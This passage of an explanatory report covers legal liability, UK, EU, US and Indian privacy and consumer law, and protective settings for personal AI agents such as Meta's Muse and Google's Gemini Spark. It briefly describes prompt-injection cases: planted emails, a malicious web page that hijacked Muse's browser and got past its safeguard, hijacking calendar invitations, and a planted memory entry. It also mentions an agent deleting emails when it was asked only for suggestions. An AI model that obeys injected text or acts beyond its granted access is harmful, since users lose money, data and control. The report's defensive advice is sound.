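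Anna is in a weaker position if the agent sends a bank transfer, for instance to pay a fake invoice. US banks generally don't have to refund a transfer that a customer authorised, even if a criminal tricked the customer into it. If the criminal tricked only the agent and Anna didn't approve the transfer, the question is again whether she had given the agent authority to pay.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK but not card payments. For credit cards, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 can make the card company jointly liable with the seller for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

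The bank transfer scheme is for cases in which a criminal deceives the customer. When a planted email misleads an agent, its user may never have seen the email. The rules don't yet specify whether deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer, so a bank and its customer could disagree about whether the scheme applies.

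## What do privacy and consumer laws require?

In the EU and the UK, a company that runs a personal agent has legal duties to everyone whose data the agent handles, including people who have never used it. US law mostly holds companies to their own promises, and the main duties in India's new privacy law don't start until 2027. Legislators wrote most of these rules before personal agents were on the market, so how they apply is partly unsettled.

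Suppose Anna lives in Leeds and connects Muse to a mailbox with ten years of messages. In one of them, her cousin Ben, who doesn't use Muse, describes his depression.

### Who is responsible for the data?

The main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept a slightly different version of it when it left the EU. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

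Anna has no duties under the GDPR because it exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes. She would lose that exemption if she used Muse to run a business. Meta isn't exempt, because the GDPR's preamble makes clear that the law still covers companies that provide the tools for household use.

Meta made a controller's decisions when it instructed Muse to keep files on Anna's friends and update them every hour, which Anna didn't ask for, and when it chose to train its models on conversations by default. Meta could argue that it is only a processor following Anna's orders, and that may work for a single summary, but not for these decisions.

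*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, states that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for what agents do with personal data. It adds that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent, so suppliers have to make sure the product suits its customers. But the ICO also lists the split between controllers and processors among the new problems that agents raise. One task can involve an agent, another company's model and several shops, and each may control a different part.

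### A legal ground for reading Ben's email

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. For Anna's own data, Meta can probably rely on its contract with her, since Muse can't summarise an email without reading it. But in a 2023 case about Facebook's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that this ground covers only uses that are "objectively indispensable" to the contract. Training a future model on Anna's requests doesn't meet that test, so Meta needs another ground for it.

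Ben has no contract with Meta and hasn't agreed to anything, so Meta would have to rely on "legitimate interests". This ground requires a lawful purpose, a real need for the data, and a judgement that Ben's interests don't outweigh the purpose. Anna's wish for a tidy inbox is an ordinary purpose, and Ben would expect her email software to process what he sends. He would be much more surprised by a permanent note about his quarrel with another cousin. Meta could therefore have a valid ground for the summary but not for the note.

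In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. The ruling helps Meta less with Ben's email, which isn't public.

Meta also has to tell Ben that it has his data. When a company gets someone's data from another source, it normally has to inform that person within a month. It can skip this if informing people would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Meta would probably rely on this exception, because writing to everyone in every user's mailbox would itself be intrusive. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that 3.9 billion people use Meta's services, which indicates the possible scale. The ICO calls using people's data without their knowledge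 "invisible processing".

### Sensitive data, and data the agent doesn't need

Information about Ben's depression is health data, which the GDPR puts in a special category along with data about religion, sexual orientation and political opinions. A company needs an extra legal ground to use such data, and legitimate interests isn't one. The usual ground is explicit consent, which Anna can give for her own data but not for Ben's.

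Two rulings by the Court of Justice make this a serious problem for anything that reads whole mailboxes. In 2022, the court held that data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly can still count as sensitive. Hospital parking receipts that point to chemotherapy would probably qualify. In the 2023 Facebook case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban can cover the whole set.

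Read literally, these rulings would threaten ordinary webmail, which regulators have tolerated for decades. But unlike a spam filter, an agent might draw conclusions about Ben's health and save them. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their agents could infer sensitive facts. If so, they need a valid ground and must tell people this could happen, or they could restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU rule for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to keep it out.

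The GDPR also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. The ICO advises organisations not to give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This is hard to reconcile with a product that stores information for later use. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured broad access from the start, since context makes an agent better, while others thought users should grant access gradually as the agent proves reliable. The ICO compares good practice to least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. By that standard, access to a whole mailbox is difficult to justify for one business trip.

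### Seeing and deleting the data

Anna can ask Meta for a copy of her data, including what Muse has inferred about her, and have mistakes corrected. She can also ask for deletion, though the right has exceptions. Meta normally has a month to respond. The ICO warns that one false entry in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, and that the remedy may range from resetting a preference to changing the model. It hasn't resolved how people can get their details out of a model that has already learned from them, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

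Ben has similar rights but would struggle to use them. To find every note about him, Meta would have to search its users' virtual machines, but its policy forbids staff to look inside them. If Meta found Anna's notes, giving them to Ben could expose her private remarks, and under the GDPR, one person's access must not harm another's rights. The planned Muse Confidential VM would make the search impossible. Meta's staff then couldn't read the notes about Ben, but he would have no way to correct them.

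The GDPR also requires adequate security. A company has 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Mac app flaw, the exposed share links and NebuSec's attack all became public before Muse reached Europe.

### What UK regulators have done about Muse

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The inclusion of the wider public matters for Ben because Muse's settings are only for its users.

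The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, which requires clear information and fair terms. On launch day, the CMA (2026) said that the way a company presents an agent must match how it works, and that its terms shouldn't surprise people about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After several weeks of talks, Meta had changed its UK terms to make them fairer. The CMA didn't specify the changes, so it isn't clear whether they affect liability for an agent's mistakes.

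Under a 2024 law, the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations under these powers, including one into Microsoft, and more than £11.8 million in fines since April. Those fines are small for a company of Meta's size, but an order to change Muse or compensate users could matter more.

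Financial rules have already shaped the UK version of Muse. The Financial Conduct Authority warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from regulation if its agent provides financial services, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK version initially can't read bank statements, balances or mortgage details. Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banks only after engaging with regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

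These regulators work with Ofcom, which oversees communications, in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to agents. The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens.

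More rules are coming in the UK. In October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. It then turned to agents, and its technology director, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO took evidence until 20 November on questions including who counts as an agent's controller, and the answers will inform a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

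The table separates what Meta has to do in the UK from what regulators advise and what Meta has merely promised.

| Commitment | Status | If Meta doesn't keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground and tell people how it uses their data | Binding law | The ICO can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Present Muse accurately and use fair terms | Binding law | The CMA can fine it, and unfair terms don't bind consumers |
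| Give the agent only the access a task needs | ICO guidance on a binding principle | Ignoring the guidance isn't an offence, but the ICO can enforce the principle |
| Report to the ICO on how Muse is developing | Voluntary promise | The ICO can still use its legal powers to demand information |
| Keep private messages out of training | Meta's own policy | It could count as misleading consumers, or as unlawful use of the data |

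The ICO and the CMA both said they would keep watching Muse, and the CMA said its talks with Meta were continuing. Neither regulator announced a formal investigation in its launch statement.

### Availability in Europe

Meta brought Muse to the EU on 7 December. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes access, training and approval as three separate choices. Separating them helps Meta comply with the GDPR, because consent to one use doesn't cover another.

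EU consumer law can also give people remedies for a faulty digital service when they provide personal data instead of paying money, unless the company uses the data only to provide the service. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI. This seems to cover an agent that negotiates with a buyer as if it were the seller, as Muse did in Toronto, although it is less clear how the rule applies to a message sent from the user's own account.

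Gemini Spark apparently hadn't reached the UK by late November, since Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, calls Muse the first agent from a Big Tech company to launch there. As of September, Google had given no reason for the delay in Europe. One possible obstacle is that Spark users can't refuse training and human review. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people have a real choice, so Google might need to separate those uses or find another legal basis for them. But there is no evidence that this caused the delay. The clearest case of a company linking a delay to regulation is Meta's decision on UK banking, which affects only one feature of Muse.

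### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

A company's promises about data affect how easily the FTC can bring a case against it. Meta has said that its ad systems don't receive Muse conversations. If that turned out to be false, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. If Meta had said nothing, the FTC would have to show that using the conversations for adverts was unfair, which is harder.

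Google and Meta are also under FTC orders from earlier cases. Google's dates from 2011, lasts 20 years and forbids it to misrepresent its privacy practices. Meta agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier order, and a new order requires it to assess the privacy risks of new products. Breaking an order can lead to large penalties, which the FTC usually can't impose for a first deceptive claim.

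About 20 states have general privacy laws. California's law treats the contents of email as sensitive when the company isn't the intended recipient, and lets residents ask to see, correct and delete their data. It would do little for Ben if he lived there, because the right to delete covers data that a company collected *from* the person asking, and Muse got his email from Anna. Virginia's deletion right also covers data obtained *about* someone. Individuals can sue under California's privacy law only over certain data breaches, and they generally can't sue under the other states' laws.

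People like Ben have sued under wiretapping laws instead. In 2013, a federal judge in California allowed claims by people without Gmail accounts who objected to Google scanning their messages to Gmail users. The court later refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a single class. A similar claim against an agent would be harder, because the agent reads emails after delivery and these laws mainly cover interception before delivery.

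EPIC's criticism of Muse is an article and not a legal complaint, so it doesn't oblige the FTC or Meta to respond.

### India

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and published the Act's rules in November 2025. The rules set up a regulator immediately but gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to meet most of their duties. India wasn't on Google's July list of places without Spark. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published on 13 November, said Muse was due there soon. Indian users may therefore have these agents for some time before the Act's main protections apply. Until then, narrower rules from 2011 cover sensitive data such as passwords and health records.

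The Act relies more on consent than the GDPR does. Anna's consent would have to be specific and would cover only the data needed for the stated purpose. The Act has no general "legitimate interests" ground, so it is hard to see what would allow a company to keep notes on Ben, and he would have a stronger argument than in Europe that it shouldn't. But the Act gives rights to access and deletion only to people who consented, so Ben would have a weaker right than in Europe to find out whether the company holds his data.

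### Age limits

Muse is for people aged 18 and over, as was the first release of Spark. In November 2026, AI experts and children's safety campaigners told TechRadar that Muse nevertheless creates severe risks for children and teenagers. They were also worried about Muse Charm, a keychain companion that Meta plans to sell. They were concerned that Muse looks like a cuddly toy while its microphones can stay on and record what happens nearby. Meta says Muse is a productivity assistant for adults. An age limit in the terms may not settle Meta's legal duties, since the ICO's children's code covers online services that children are likely to use, even if they are intended for adults. India's Act will require a parent's verifiable consent for anyone under 18 and will restrict tracking of children.

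## What can a user or an employer do to reduce the risk?

A user can limit how much an attacker or a mistaken agent could reach, even though she can't fix a flaw in Muse or Gemini Spark. The table lists the main measures, roughly in the order a new user meets them. Meta and GeekRadar describe Muse's settings. Google and Zapier, a company that sells tools for connecting apps, describe Spark's.

| Measure | In Muse | In Gemini Spark | What the user loses |
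|---|---|---|---|
| Connect few accounts | Choose them under Connectors in Settings | Switch apps off under Settings, Personal Intelligence, Connected Apps | Help that combines several accounts |
| Allow reading before writing | Yes, if the connected service supports it | Apparently not; the switch covers the whole app | She has to send drafts herself |
| Keep approval for sending and paying | On from the start | On from the start | Tasks wait until she answers |
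| Refuse training | Settings, Data controls, "Help improve our AI models" | Only by turning off Keep Activity, which also stops Spark | Nothing obvious in Muse; all of Spark |
| Use a separate email account | Connect only that mailbox | Needs a second Google account | The agent misses mail sent to her main address |
| Review memory | Tell Muse to forget specific things | Delete saved activity and remembered details | The agent has to learn her preferences again |
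| Disconnect services | Any time, in Settings | Any time, in the Connected Apps settings | The agent can't do tasks that need them |

### Choosing what to connect

Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* tells people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want the company to use for training AI. Almost every mailbox contains such information, so anyone who followed this advice would leave Gmail disconnected and lose much of the reason for using Spark.

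It's more practical to start by connecting only the accounts that one task needs. To plan a business trip, Anna's agent needs her calendar and booking emails, but not her photos or files. She can add another account when a task fails without it. She should also check the connected apps now and then, because Gemini can connect some when she types their names in a request.

Read-only access suits the first few weeks, when a user doesn't yet know what mistakes the agent makes. The agent can suggest replies, and she can see how many she would have regretted sending. ChatGPT offers finer control by letting users set a default permission for their apps and a different one for a single connected account, although OpenAI says not every app supports the same settings.

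A separate email account is more trouble to set up, but it keeps the most dangerous messages away from the agent. If Anna uses a new address for travel and shopping and connects her agent only to that account, the agent never sees the password-reset links for her bank or her main email. This works only if she doesn't make the new address the recovery address for anything important. With Spark she would need a second Google account, which would start with an empty calendar. She could share only the busy times from her main calendar with it, so the agent could find gaps without seeing what her appointments are. Attackers can still write to the new address, but a hijacked agent would find much less there.

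### Making approval prompts count

*Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (Kantra, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says approving so many leads to "approval fatigue", though the figure doesn't prove that users stopped reading the prompts, since most of the requests may have been fine.

Anna will probably not read every prompt in full, so she should first check whatever she can't take back. For an email, she should check the recipient, any attachment, and any address or account number in the text. For a purchase, she should check the item as well as the total, because Link holds her responsible if the agent buys the wrong thing.

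Standing permissions reduce the number of approval prompts, and they are safest when limited to a named recipient. Anna is exposed to fewer mistakes if she lets the agent send travel plans to her sister than if she lets it answer all messages about something she is selling.

### Training and memory

A Muse user loses almost nothing by refusing training, so there is little reason to leave the setting on. Google also turns Keep Activity on by default for adults. A Spark user who turns it off can delete past activity at the same time, but Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. Turning it off also disables connected apps in the Gemini web app and on iPhones, which leaves the user with an ordinary chatbot.

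Neither setting limits what the agent remembers for its own use. Anna can ask Muse what it has recorded about her and her friends, and tell it to forget anything she doesn't want it to keep. She should look for instructions as well as facts, because an entry telling the agent to copy her travel plans to an unfamiliar address could come from a planted email. The model writes the answer, so it may leave things out. James learned more in September by asking Muse for the files themselves.

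Google has separate instructions for removing something that Gemini remembers from a connected app, according to a copy of its privacy notice on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

### Sharing, updating and leaving

Anyone who has a Muse share link can use it, so these links suit an event calendar better than a loan application. Anna can instead download a private document and email it to the person who needs it. That person's copy won't change when Anna updates the original.

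Automatic updates protect the apps on a user's phone and computer once the company has released a fix. They don't affect the virtual machine in the cloud, which Meta or Google has to update.

Removing the app from a phone doesn't stop an agent that runs in the cloud. When Anna stops using the agent, she should disconnect each service in the agent's settings, then cancel the agent's access in each service's own settings. Google, for example, lists the outside apps linked to an account and lets the owner delete each link. The second step matters after a break-in, because a thief may have copied the token. If she typed a password into the agent's browser, she should change it and sign out of all other sessions. She also has to delete her saved conversations and memories, since disconnecting a mailbox doesn't remove what the agent has already copied.

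### Would these measures have helped in the known cases?

Opting out of training would have made no difference in any of these cases, because it limits only what the company does with the data.

| Case | Would have prevented it | Would have reduced the loss | Would have done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NebuSec's malicious web page | No user setting, once Muse had opened the page | Fewer connected accounts, read-only tokens, less in memory | Approval prompts; updating the phone app |
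| Wardle's attack on the Mac app | Not installing the Mac app | Fewer connected accounts and devices; perhaps approval prompts | Updating the app before Meta had a fix |
| The share links Claroc found | Sending a file instead of a link | Leaving names and account numbers off the page | Read-only access to email |
| Yue's deleted emails | Read-only access | Giving the agent a separate mailbox | Telling the agent in the chat to wait |
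| The buyer at Robb's home | Approving each message to buyers | Choosing a public place for the pickup | A separate email account |
| The hotel booked twice | Perhaps checking with the hotel before any second attempt | Checking the card account soon afterwards | Read-only access to email |
| Calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini | Keeping the calendar disconnected | Keeping the boiler and window shutters disconnected | Avoiding share links |

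NebuSec's code took over Muse's browser and then got past Sentinel, and no setting gives the user control over either. Anna could have avoided the attack only by keeping Muse away from that page, which is hard when the agent chooses which sites to visit. If she had connected fewer accounts, the attacker would have had fewer tokens to take. With only a calendar and a mailbox for bookings connected, for example, there would have been no token for her work files. Her conversations with Muse would have been exposed whatever she had connected.

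Read-only access would have cost Yue very little, since she had asked OpenClaw only for suggestions.

### Matching the task to the access

A user can decide whether to delegate a task by checking how many of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two it needs. The properties are access to text written by strangers, access to private data, and the power to act or communicate.

An agent doing research on the open web reads text written by strangers and uses a browser that can send information out, so such research is best done without private data. An agent with no connected accounts is well suited to tasks such as comparing hotels or explaining a parking fine, and the worst likely result is then a bad recommendation.

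An agent that summarises an inbox handles both private data and text from strangers, so it shouldn't be able to send anything out. Read-only access mostly prevents this, but Muse could still send data through its browser. Read-only access is therefore reasonable for a mailbox of bookings and deliveries, but riskier for a main inbox full of password-reset links.

To tidy a folder of Anna's own documents, an agent needs private data and write access, but no text from strangers. The main danger is that the agent makes a mistake, so she should keep a backup. An agent can also work unattended on changes that are private and easy to reverse, such as adding items to her shopping list.

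Replying to customers, buying things and rebooking a delayed flight need all three, so a person should approve each message and payment. Few people would gain enough to justify the possible loss from giving an agent access to their bank account or medical records, or from letting it delete things in bulk unsupervised.

### When staff connect work accounts

An employee can install Muse on her own phone and connect it to her work email without telling anyone. Security teams call this shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval. Customers' data may then end up on a virtual machine that belongs to neither the company nor the customer.

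Muse shows its user a record of what it has done, but Columbus found no equivalent for employers when he examined it for VentureBeat in September. In both Meta's launch documents and the product he tested, he found no console for administrators, no way to export the record to a company's security monitoring system, and no link to data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving a company.

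In VentureBeat's tests, seven requests in plain English produced a working app for tracking sales deals, and Muse wrote a row of data into a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. An employee would need little skill to do the same. The spreadsheet belonged to a personal account, so the tests don't show whether a company's own controls would have detected the change.

It isn't clear how common this is, because Columbus found no figures on how often people use Muse at work. Security Arsenal's *Meta's Muse Personal AI Agent* (2026), a guide published two days after the launch, calls AI agents the fastest-growing unmanaged attack surface in business, but Security Arsenal is a security vendor with a commercial interest in that view.

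### What administrators can control

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides agent security into layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture, the software that runs the model, and the tools. An employer can't change the first three in a consumer product like Muse, but it controls the work accounts that Muse would use as tools and can block most of the ways Muse could access them.

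| How the agent gets in | What an administrator can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A connector that the employee approves on the mail service's sign-in page | Block unknown apps, or require an administrator's approval for each | An approved app may have wider access than it needs |
| An API key, a long password for software, that the employee gives the agent | Limit who can create keys, and check the logs of new ones | Some services let any user create a key |
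| A work password typed into the agent's cloud browser | Allow sign-ins only from devices the company manages | Services outside the company's sign-in system |
| The agent's app on a work computer | Use device management software to block the app | An employee's own computer |
| Work email forwarded to a personal account | Block automatic forwarding | Messages that people forward by hand |

Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both offer the controls in the first row. These controls rely on OAuth, the standard that services use to issue access tokens to outside apps. Administrators can see a list of the apps that have tokens and cancel those tokens. Columbus warns that API keys don't appear in these lists. To find a key, a security team has to check the records of the service that issued it.

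The safest connector for staff may be one their employer has examined and approved. ad-cloud-sec (2026), a security practitioner's blog, describes a review of Anthropic's connector between Claude and Microsoft 365. The connector had no write permission and could open only what the signed-in employee could open. According to the blog's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, that limit is weaker for administrators because their roles can give them access to other people's data, which the connector inherits. Administrators should therefore connect an ordinary account and use the privileged one only for administration.

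Employer-run accounts also take some choices away from staff. Google says people who use Gemini through a work account can't turn off or delete their saved activity themselves. In ChatGPT, an employer's policy can block an action, so the employee is never asked to approve it.

If a company bans agents without offering an alternative, staff may turn to personal phones and forwarded emails, which are harder to detect. The company can instead offer an approved agent for low-risk work and specify which data must stay out of it, such as customer records and passwords.

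When an employee leaves, the administrator should suspend her account, cancel its tokens and delete any API keys she created. Emails that her Muse has already copied will stay on her virtual machine, where the employer can't search for them or delete them.
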